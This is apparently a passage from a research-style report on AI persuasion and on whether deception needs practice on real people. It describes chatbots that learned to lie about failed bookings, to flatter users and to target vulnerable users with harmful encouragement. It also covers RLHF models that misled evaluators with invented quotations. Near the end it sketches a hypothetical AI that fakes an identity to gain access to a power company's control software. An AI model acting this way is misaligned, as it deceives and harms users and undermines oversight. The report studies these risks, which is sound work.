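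Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 study, instructing GPT-4o to use facts reduced the accuracy of its claims from 78% to 62%. In the contest with experts, false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. A system with no particular skill at lying could therefore mislead people in a short chat if they can't check what it says. Keeping up a lie to someone who does check is harder, and these experiments didn't test it.

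### How much practice the models had

The models, like the human persuaders, had some practice, because developers had post-trained them partly on human ratings. They also benefited from experiments on other people, because the researchers instructed them to use the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study. They didn't have to discover by trial and error that facts would work better than stories.

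Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or attentive questions did no better than those who relied on facts. That makes it less likely that the experts lost because they chose the wrong approach. But they were working in an unfamiliar medium, since debaters usually speak to a room and here they had to type. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This also prevented them from pasting in prepared arguments, as a campaigner working online could have done.

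The people being persuaded were also paid strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested.

Still, the contest is evidence against the expectation that people with long practice would easily beat models at influencing others. The models got any practice they had through training, and none of them needed a canvasser's career of conversations.

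### How long the effects lasted, and how far they reach

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the average shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for those who had talked to an AI, and from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, for those who had talked to a human persuader. The AI's remaining effect was 1.5 points larger, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. When people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave, whether it had been with the AI or a canvasser.

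So the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the humans', which might have happened if people had been too overwhelmed to argue back. But a 1.5-point lead is small, and a persuader who needs people to stay persuaded would probably have to keep talking to them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive success in studies hasn't carried over into the real world, because an AI that can win a debate still can't get people to listen. Outside experiments, a canvasser's ability to get a stranger to stop and talk might matter more than anything she says afterwards.

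Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence may be harder than these results suggest. He counts influence as persuasion only if it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Most of what made AI effective in these contests was closer to persuasion in this sense than to manipulation, although many of the reasons were false. Supplying 37 claims about immigration policy in 15 minutes doesn't show that a model could find out what an employee fears and use it against her.

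## What training on people's reactions adds

The companies that built the models had already trained them partly on people's ratings, so the contests with experts can't show how much of the models' skill came from feedback. A better test would give one copy of a model successful conversations to imitate, give another information about what had changed people's minds, and have both argue with new people. Hackenburg and colleagues did something close to this in a study of UK adults published in *Science* in December 2025.

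### Imitating success and predicting it

The researchers collected tens of thousands of conversations in which a model argued for a political position, and recorded how far each person's opinion moved. They then used these records in two ways to improve two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

One way was to fine-tune the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, so that they would learn to write like a successful persuader. The other was to use a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from what both sides had said so far, how much the person's opinion would change. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose which one to send. The researchers didn't use these predictions to retrain the persuading model.

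Suppose the model is arguing for a 20 mph limit on residential streets, and a woman says this would lengthen her drive to work. The model writes 12 replies, and the reward model predicts how she would rate the policy after each one. Three of the 12 might look like this.

| Possible reply | Predicted rating, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Tells the story of a child hit by a car | 41 |
| Says that most of her neighbours support the limit | 44 |
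| Points out that a mile at 20 mph takes only a minute longer than at 30 | 52 |

She sees only the third reply. If she answers that drivers will ignore the limit anyway, the model writes 12 more replies and the reward model again selects one.

Imitation added 0.26 points to the models' effect on opinion, which could easily be chance. The reward model added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3. That gain is about half the size of AI's lead over elite debaters in the 2026 contests. The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

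Imitation may have failed because opinions change for many reasons. A conversation can rank among the most persuasive because the person was about to change her mind anyway. Even when the model did persuade her, a single good argument may have been responsible, and a model that imitates the conversation copies the rest of it too. The reward model also learned from the less persuasive conversations, so it could learn what distinguished the successful ones.

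This is good evidence that information about people's reactions helps, but it isn't quite evidence for practice. The people in the reward model's records were reacting to GPT-4o, not to the Llama models, which learned nothing from one conversation to the next. The Llama models were like a salesman whose adviser has studied a colleague's calls and tells him which of his own ideas to use. The result therefore also fits the view that records are enough, provided they show how each attempt turned out.

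The reward model helped the companies' finished models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points to a starting effect of 9.8. It made no difference in one experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and added 0.80 points in a later one with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, where it chose among 20 replies at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, so choosing between them made less difference. The companies' own training on ratings may also have already provided some of the same benefit.

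A developer could probably get larger gains from the method. In each conversation, the model had instructions to use a particular approach, such as telling stories or giving facts. The reward model could only choose among replies written under those instructions, so it couldn't switch to facts when stories were failing.

### How far models get without it

The same study measured how persuasion improves with scale. The researchers trained open models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters on the same 100,000 example conversations, without ratings or rewards. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training added 1.83 points to a model's effect on opinion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Pre-training the largest model took about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, which on this trend would add nearly 7 points.

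Some human feedback may have reached these models through their training examples, even though they learned from static text. The examples came from a collection called UltraChat. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) describes UltraChat as conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, one of them instructed to behave like a human user. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings, so a model that imitates ChatGPT picks up habits that people had rewarded, without anyone rating the model itself.

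This second-hand feedback can't easily explain why larger models persuaded better, because all the models had the same examples. The feedback may have raised all their scores, and larger models might have copied the examples more skilfully, which would account for some of the difference. Still, more pre-training seems to make a model more persuasive even when the feedback stays the same, which we wouldn't expect if influence had to be practised on people.

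That view also predicts, however, that training on reactions should do more for a model than the same effort spent on making it larger, and here the figures support it. On the trend above, it would take about 18 times as much computing power to gain the 2.32 points that the reward model added:

10^(2.32 / 1.83) ≈ 18.5

Pre-training even a small modern model with 18 times the computing power would cost many times more than collecting the reactions. The conversations in the study lasted about nine minutes on average, so 56,283 of them would cost about $170,000 at the $20 an hour that *Risks from AI persuasion* assumed. But about 6 of the smaller Llama's 9 points came before the reward model chose any replies.

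Among the companies' finished models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both thought to be considerably larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although the two differed only in their post-training. OpenAI describes its major updates to GPT-4o in this period as changes to the model's personality and helpfulness. If the March version was one of these, OpenAI's general post-training increased persuasion more than the researchers' reward model did, even though persuasion was not its goal. Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from ratings and how much from better examples.

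People's reactions can also help a model during a conversation, with no further training. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, while a conversation with it moved opinion by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. In a conversation, the model can answer the person's particular doubts. It can also make many more claims than in a 200-word message, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing the person's replies.

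### A side effect on accuracy

The reward model only predicted changes of opinion, but using it also made the Llama models less accurate. They made about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did little for persuasion. Between the two versions of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points.

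The researchers also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive, based on the AI model, instructions and training used. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. About 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. False claims look more like a by-product of trying to say a lot. They are bad for the people who believe them, but producing them isn't much of a step towards skilled deception, because the model gained nothing from the claims being false. Feedback is more likely to teach deception if people react worse to an honest answer than to a lie.

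### Chatbots trained to win approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) created situations where this was true, using language models to simulate all of the users.

The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 8B with safety training. In each round, it talked with the simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then retrained it to produce more conversations like the approved ones and fewer like the others. They repeated this with each new version until user satisfaction stopped rising.

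| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure |
| Advice | Can't decide whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user tries it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

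In the booking setting, the user couldn't see the error message and tended to disapprove if the chatbot admitted that something had gone wrong. Over the rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or asked for more details as if it hadn't yet tried to book anything.

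The lie about the booking meets the functional test in *AI Deception*. The user believes something false, approves because of it, and training rewards the chatbot for the approval. It also wasn't an ordinary mistake, because the error message was in the text the chatbot was responding to.

This took only a few rounds, although the chatbot had behaved almost entirely well at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. After the same kind of training, harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

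### Picking out the vulnerable

People who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction probably wouldn't all reward it for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Most rewarded sensible advice. The rest rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions didn't have to make users sound gullible for this to happen, as long as they distinguished the two kinds of user in some way.

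A simple example shows why training favours this. Suppose that 100 people talk to the chatbot, and 98 approve only of sensible advice while two approve only of encouragement. The chatbot gets 98 thumbs-ups if it gives everybody sensible advice, and two if it encourages everybody. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can get all 100. The gain over sensible advice for everybody is small, but the chatbot will tend to learn to do this if nothing in the training penalises it.

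Targeting was much less useful in the political study, where tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point even when Hackenburg and colleagues trained reward models on people's opinions, age, education and party. The tasks are very different, though. To persuade a particular voter, a model has to find an argument that works better on her than on other people, while the therapy chatbot only had to sort users into two groups and give one group what they already wanted.

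Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm, with only partial success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about having booked the ticket, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The second model often failed to recognise this as harmful.

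The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The chatbot nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user, and quite often it proposed misleading the user for that purpose. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this doesn't prove intent.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, so the experiment shows what a chatbot learns if some people react this way, not how many people do. They accept that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took up the harmful behaviour always had a good experience. The booking setting depends less on a guess about how people react. Like the simulated users, a real customer can't see that a booking has failed, and she will probably be pleased to hear that she has a ticket until she finds out that she doesn't.

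### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings. One model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs.

For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own.

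After the training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often people accepted an output that was wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
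| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. In the question task, the model had defended wrong answers before training too, but sometimes so badly that it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented quotations and statistics that the readers found convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

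The models hadn't practised on these evaluators. Their rewards came from reward models and automatic tests, so if the results are sound, what worked on these substitutes for human judgement also worked on the evaluators. Practice on a good enough imitation of people's reactions would then be enough, at least for this kind of misleading.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises serious doubts about how the researchers trained the models. (Carroll also helped run the experiment with simulated users, so he accepts that training on feedback can go wrong.) The three went through the code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the model didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so they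 couldn't check whether an answer was right. This meant that training could only teach the model to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with complete passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the signs that the model was exploiting the reward disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests on people, or the training for the other reward model or the programming task, where the training program had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

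The human results are therefore little help in estimating how often ordinary training makes models misleading. They may still be a fair guide to an unusual but important situation, in which the model can't work out the truth and whatever rewards the model can't check its answers. This could happen when an overseer judges an AI system's work in a field where nobody knows the answer.

### An update that users liked

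The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved real users on a much larger scale. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward for thumbs-ups and changes related to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The results of OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the model's standing instructions.

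In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret. Someone who liked being told she was right to quit her job may feel differently when the rent is due. It would help less with a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot but remains satisfied with it.

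Unlike the experiment with simulated users, this episode involved real people whose reactions nobody had designed. But it is weaker evidence of what feedback does, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of the effect, saying only that user feedback probably amplified the problem. The episode shows a model learning to please people, but gives no sign that it learned to get them to do anything in particular.

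Paid annotators' preferences remained the main reward for Meta's social chat models. Annotators make mistakes too, but they have less reason than users to want a particular answer. The woman who was about to lend her savings wants to hear that the man is trustworthy, while an annotator reading the conversation has nothing to lose by hearing that he may not be. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas a user tells the chatbot about herself as she talks.

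### Ability, choice or willingness

Feedback might give a model a new ability, pick out the best of what it can already do, or make it more likely to do things it used to avoid. These possibilities would call for different precautions, because keeping a model away from people wouldn't remove an ability it already has.

The reward model in the political study only chose among replies that the Llama models had written, and it did not change those models. But choices add up over a conversation. A Llama model picking one of its 12 replies at random at each of seven turns would match all of the reward model's choices about once in 36 million conversations. So a model can be capable of writing each reply and still have practically no chance of putting them all together in one conversation.

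It is less clear where the knowledge behind those choices came from. GPT-4o's earlier training included a great deal of writing about persuasion, so it might have chosen well without the researchers' results. The study didn't check how well a copy that hadn't been trained on the 56,283 conversations would choose among the same 12 replies. If that copy did as well as the trained one, the conversations would have added nothing to what GPT-4o had already learned from text. If it did no better than chance, the knowledge must have come from people's reactions.

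In the experiment with simulated users, training probably changed the chatbot's tendency to deceive more than its ability. A chatbot can already write "your flight is booked" when it isn't. The training method could only reinforce answers that the chatbot sometimes gave, so the chatbot must have produced a few lies or evasions by chance. If it lied once in 1,000 conversations and each round of training doubled the odds of a lie, it would be lying about half the time after ten rounds. GPT-4o's flattery seems similar, since the model had been trained on many compliments and could already write them.

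The programs in Wen's experiment are the most likely example of a new ability. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. The model may have learned to anticipate what people check. But it had trained on simple tests much like the students', so it may just have learned to write programs that handle simple cases. The limit on program length may also have made the programs dense and hard to read, as Chandna and colleagues suggest.

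With enough rounds of training, choosing among existing answers is no longer clearly different from learning something new. Each round starts from the answers that the last one made common, so a chatbot can arrive by small steps at answers the original would almost never have given. A few rounds of thumbs-ups are more like the experience of the fast learners in the hiding game, who already understood other people's minds and needed only about ten tries.

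Overseers would find it hard to catch such a quick change with general tests. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their chatbots after training, and the scores often barely changed. The therapy chatbot that had learned to single out 2% of its users scored no worse than it had before training.

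## Whether games and simulated people can replace real ones

The chatbot that learned to lie about a booking had practised only on simulated users. Poker programs have learned to bluff by playing against copies of themselves. If this kind of practice carries over to people, a developer could give a system as much of it as its computing power allows, and the public would not see the early, clumsy attempts.

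### Why bluffing pays in poker

Suppose Ann and Bob are playing for a pot of £1. Ann's hand is equally likely to be strong, which beats Bob's, or weak, which loses to it. She can bet another £1 or give up the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold or call by putting in £1 himself. If he calls, the better hand wins everything.

Ann always bets with a strong hand. The table shows what she wins over four typical hands, two strong and two weak, depending on how often she also bets with a weak one.

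| Ann bluffs with | If Bob always folds | If Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| No weak hands | £2 | £4 |
| Half her weak hands | £3 | £3 |
| All her weak hands | £4 | £2 |

If Ann never bluffs, Bob will learn to fold, and she will win £2. If she always bluffs, he will learn to call, and she will again win £2. If she makes one bluff for every two bets with a strong hand, Bob risks £1 to win £2 and is wrong two times in three:

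1/3 × £2 − 2/3 × £1 = 0

He gains nothing by calling and nothing by folding, so Ann wins £3 whatever he does.

A program can find this ratio by *self-play*, in which it plays a copy of itself and both adjust towards what has won. If one side rarely bluffs, the other folds more often, which makes bluffing profitable until it becomes so common that the other side starts calling more. With a suitable learning method, the average of their play approaches the balanced ratio. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used a far more elaborate version of this idea to build Libratus, which worked out its strategy from the rules, without studying hands played by people. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands. Each night it improved its responses to bet sizes the professionals had been using, so it learned a little from them, but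 it could already bluff before it played them.

These bluffs pass the functional test for deception, yet the program needs only the right ratio, not a model of what its opponent is thinking. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a balanced strategy at least breaks even over time against anybody, so people's habits can't hurt the program, though they could still help it. If Bob is timid and always folds, Ann could win £4 by bluffing with every weak hand, but a program that has only played itself can't have learned that Bob is timid.

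### Bargaining against a copy

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) tested what self-play teaches in negotiation, where both sides can lose because either can walk away. Two players had to divide some books, hats and balls by typing messages. Each item was worth a different amount to each player, and neither could see the other's values. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each player, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree.

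The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then trained a copy by reinforcement learning, having it practise against the original. They also tried having the model plan ahead. Before sending a message, it wrote ten possible ones, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the best average result.

The improved models sometimes pretended to want items that were worth nothing to them so that they could concede them later. In one negotiation, only the hats were worth anything to the model, but its opening request included the books too. When the human player refused, the model offered to take just the hats. It scored the maximum of 10 points, and the person scored 6.

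Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training records were generally honest. But the model had learned to negotiate from those records before it practised, so this isn't deception learned without human data. The tactic may also require less cunning than it appears to, since a model that simply asks for too much and then backs down would behave in much the same way.

The table shows the average scores of the model and its partner, counting failed negotiations as zero.

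| Training | Against the simulated partner | Deals reached | Against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 88% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 77% |
| With self-play | 7.1 to 4.2 | 90% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67% |
| With planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 93% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57% |

Self-play and planning together raised the model's score against the simulated partner by 2.9 points but did not raise its score against people. The model outscored the people it faced and got better terms when they reached a deal, but people walked away so often that it would have scored about as well by imitation alone.

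The model had learned to make the same demand repeatedly in different words. The simulated partner eventually gave in, but many people preferred to get nothing than agree. The model also often opened a message with "deal" and then made a counter-offer. People in the human records rarely kept bargaining after that word, so the trick appeared to work in the model's simulations. Lewis and colleagues report that it frustrated real partners.

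A partner that kept learning might have stopped giving in. The researchers kept the partner fixed because, when both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language.

### What Cicero took from human games

The board game Diplomacy combines bargaining with betrayal. Seven players fight over a map of Europe as it was before the First World War. A player needs allies to get far, so players negotiate in private before they all reveal their moves at once, but nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

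Self-play is less reliable here because there can be several stable ways to play. Drivers who have only met copies of themselves could settle on the left side of the road or the right, and either works until they meet drivers who chose the other. In 2021, researchers at Meta used self-play, without any human games, to train a program for a version of Diplomacy without messages. They found evidence that its strategy was incompatible with those of programs whose training had started from human games. More self-play wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the strategy already works when the program plays with copies of itself.

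Meta's next program, Cicero, therefore stayed close to human play. It learned to write messages by training on records of tens of thousands of online games. To choose its moves, it predicted what the other players would do from the board and the conversation, assuming they would look for good moves but stay close to how people usually play. It then wrote messages that fitted its plan. In 2022 Meta reported that Cicero had played 40 online games against 82 people, scored more than twice their average, and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

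Although Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, Peter Park and colleagues pointed out a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then told England that it would help defend against such a move. But deception wasn't a general strength of Cicero's. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and concluded that it won through its tactics and had difficulty with both deception and persuasion. Human records and planning were therefore enough for Cicero to beat most people at a game of negotiation, even though its wins didn't come from negotiating.

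### Language models that practise on each other

More recently, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play a game about lying. It was based on *Among Us*, in which a crew has to work out which of its members is an impostor. They rewarded each crew member's message according to how far it moved the others' suspicions towards the real impostor, which gave the models feedback on every message instead of only at the end of the game. This method doubled the crew's win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, without any examples of people playing. But all the players were models, so the result doesn't show whether the messages would have convinced a person.

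An earlier program for Werewolf, a similar game, did play against people. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose several things to say or do, and used reinforcement learning to train a second program to choose among them. They reported that the system played about as well as people did. This result is encouraging for the method, but Werewolf players need to fool people only for minutes, and everyone knows from the rules to expect lies.

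Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to make small models more persuasive, with another model as the listener. The listener chose one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the persuader's reward depended on how far that position moved. The trained persuaders also did better against listeners they hadn't trained on, so they hadn't merely found one model's quirks. But those listeners were language models too, and may share many of the same weaknesses. The 45 people in the study only read transcripts and judged whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable, and they found that most were.

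One result suggests that this listener was too easy to persuade over repeated exchanges. GPT-4o moved it by an average of 0.06 steps with a single message and 0.62 steps over several rounds, about ten times as far. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested GPT-4o on people, a conversation moved opinion only about one and a half times as far as a single message. The topics, scales and messages differed, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

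### Predicting the results of experiments

A simulated person is useful for practice only if it reacts roughly as people do. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary participant and a message from an experiment, then asked how this person would answer the survey. They repeated this with different imaginary participants and messages to calculate the effect GPT-4 predicted for each message.

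The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. In 2026 *Nature* published the completed study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. The correlation remained high for experiments that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have been reproducing results from that data.

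We would expect this if records of human behaviour are enough without practice on people. It also answers part of the causal argument for practice, because researchers had assigned the messages in these experiments at random, so GPT-4 was predicting the messages' effects.

GPT-4 was much better at ranking messages than at estimating the size of their effects. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, its estimates were about twice the real effects. People also overestimate the effects, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages really move opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 8 correlate perfectly with the truth. A campaign could use those predictions to pick the best message, but it could easily misjudge whether a message is worth the anger it will cause. Bickley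 notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

GPT-4 also did worse on a second collection of 15 "megastudies", very large experiments that each compare many ways of achieving the same thing, though it still roughly matched experts. A persuader's task is closer to predicting the results of these megastudies. It is fairly easy to predict that a moving story will have more effect than a dull paragraph on another subject, but harder to choose among a dozen sensible replies to the same objection. A high correlation across varied experiments doesn't show that a model can make that choice.

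A model can predict the average person and still fail to predict a particular one. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study of "digital twins", which are models set up to answer as specific individuals would. The study found that the twins don't yet reproduce those individuals' views. A system that practises on an engineer's twin would therefore be practising on a model whose views differ from the engineer's.

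More data on real people can improve the simulations. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for experiments not in its training data were 36% closer to the distribution of people's real answers. Practice on such a simulation needs no new people, but it depends on the 400,491 participants who answered earlier surveys.

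Even a model that can only rank messages could do harm. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID-19 vaccines. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging existing ones.

### Simulated people who change their minds

A survey experiment usually ends after one message, but to practise conversation, a system needs a simulated person whose beliefs change realistically from one reply to the next. Moore and colleagues used PersuasionTrace to test whether simulated people do this. They asked real people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, then compared these people with simulated ones.

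The real people fell into two groups of similar size. One moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100, and the other by about 44. Most of the second group's change came early, and some of it wore off before the end.

The researchers then built three kinds of simulated person. The first was an ordinary language model told to play the part. The second also had a description of how the relevant beliefs are related, for example that someone who thinks short videos damage attention is more likely to think social media makes people stupid. In the third, a separate program stored these beliefs as probabilities and updated them after each message, while the language model only interpreted the messages and wrote the replies.

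To test whether the simulations were too easily persuaded, the researchers used a persuader that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. Both simulations that relied on a language model's own judgement moved further in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, by about 8 and 10 points. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the simulated person's rating at 3 out of 100, while repetition took it to 92. Among six persuaders, five of them advanced models, repetition ranked second with one of these simulations, first with the other, and last with the simulation that stored its beliefs separately.

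Some simulated people were also much easier to persuade in one direction than the other. GPT-5 moved one from 1 to 93 when arguing for letting felons vote, but couldn't move it at all from 99 when arguing against. Simulated people can also be sycophantic and vary less than real ones, a known problem described in Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*. A simulation may therefore include no one who hates being told what to think.

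The simulation with separate beliefs resisted repetition, but the evidence that it behaves like a person is weaker. A language model rated its conversations as human-like as real ones (81 against 80 out of 100, with about 64 for the other two simulations), but a language model may not be a good judge of that. All three simulations had almost the same error when the researchers compared them with how real people's beliefs had changed. The researchers also assumed, without testing it on people, that repetition doesn't persuade them. Psychologists have often found that people rate a statement as somewhat truer if they have heard it before, so a realistic simulation may need to be somewhat persuaded by repetition.

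### Finding the errors that training passes on

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including behavior that exploits the simulated person's mistakes. Each kind of mistake should produce a distinct pattern in how the trained system behaves with real people.

| Mistake in the simulated person | What a system may learn from it | What would reveal it with real people |
|---|---|---|
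| Gives in to repetition | To repeat itself | It persuades little better than a program that only repeats the claim |
| Never walks away | To hold out for everything | Better deals, but fewer of them |
| Is easier to move one way | To argue well for one side only | Its gains disappear when it argues the other side |
| Reacts too strongly | To annoy people for small gains | The real effect is a fraction of the simulated one |
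| Never checks a claim | To tell lies that are easy to expose | Its effect vanishes once people can look things up |

A suitable test would randomly assign people to talk to the original model, the trained model, or a program that only repeats the claim. It should count everyone who leaves early, since Lewis and colleagues' most aggressive model looked excellent when people who walked away were excluded. Part of the test should let participants check facts, and the researchers should ask for their opinions again some weeks later. Moore and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether trained persuaders succeed with real people.

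Such a test needn't be large. If changes of opinion vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 700 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 3 points. Three groups would require about 2,100 conversations, compared with the 56,283 that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. A developer could therefore do nearly all the practice on simulations, use a few thousand real conversations to find and correct the simulations' errors, and then train again.

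The test would miss the opposite mistake, where real people fall for a tactic that the simulated person resists. Training would steer the system away from such a tactic, so the finished system would never use it. The fundraiser who called a lonely donor in the evenings had found a tactic that works on lonely people. A simulated donor who isn't lonely between calls might not respond to it, in which case a system that practised on her wouldn't learn it. To find these mistakes, researchers would have to take some of the tactics that failed in simulation and try them on real people, which would be hard to justify for the most manipulative ones.

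## Whether findings from short conversations extend to sustained manipulation

Researchers can't ethically manipulate people for months in ways that could seriously harm them, so most experiments on AI persuasion last minutes, and nobody loses much if the persuader fails. In the catastrophic scenarios, a system might have to deceive people for weeks or months while some of them look for signs of deception. The evidence on sustained manipulation comes from a week-long experiment, from criminals, and from a few incidents in which AI agents (models that can use tools and act on the internet) dealt with people who hadn't agreed to take part.

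### What a longer deception requires

Suppose a system poses as a freelance engineer called Daniel to get an employee of a power company to give it access to the control software. It has to keep Daniel's story consistent, recruit someone to speak as him on the phone, get past the security team, and persuade the employee to do something she could be fired for. The table compares these tasks with a chat about policy. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

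| Task | How often feedback arrives | Cost of a failed attempt | Does one failure end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute chat about policy | With every reply | Almost nothing | No, the next person knows nothing about it |
| Keeping up a false identity | With every reply, but replies seldom show whether she believes it | Low for a slip, high if she learns that Daniel doesn't exist | She may excuse a slip, but proof ends it |
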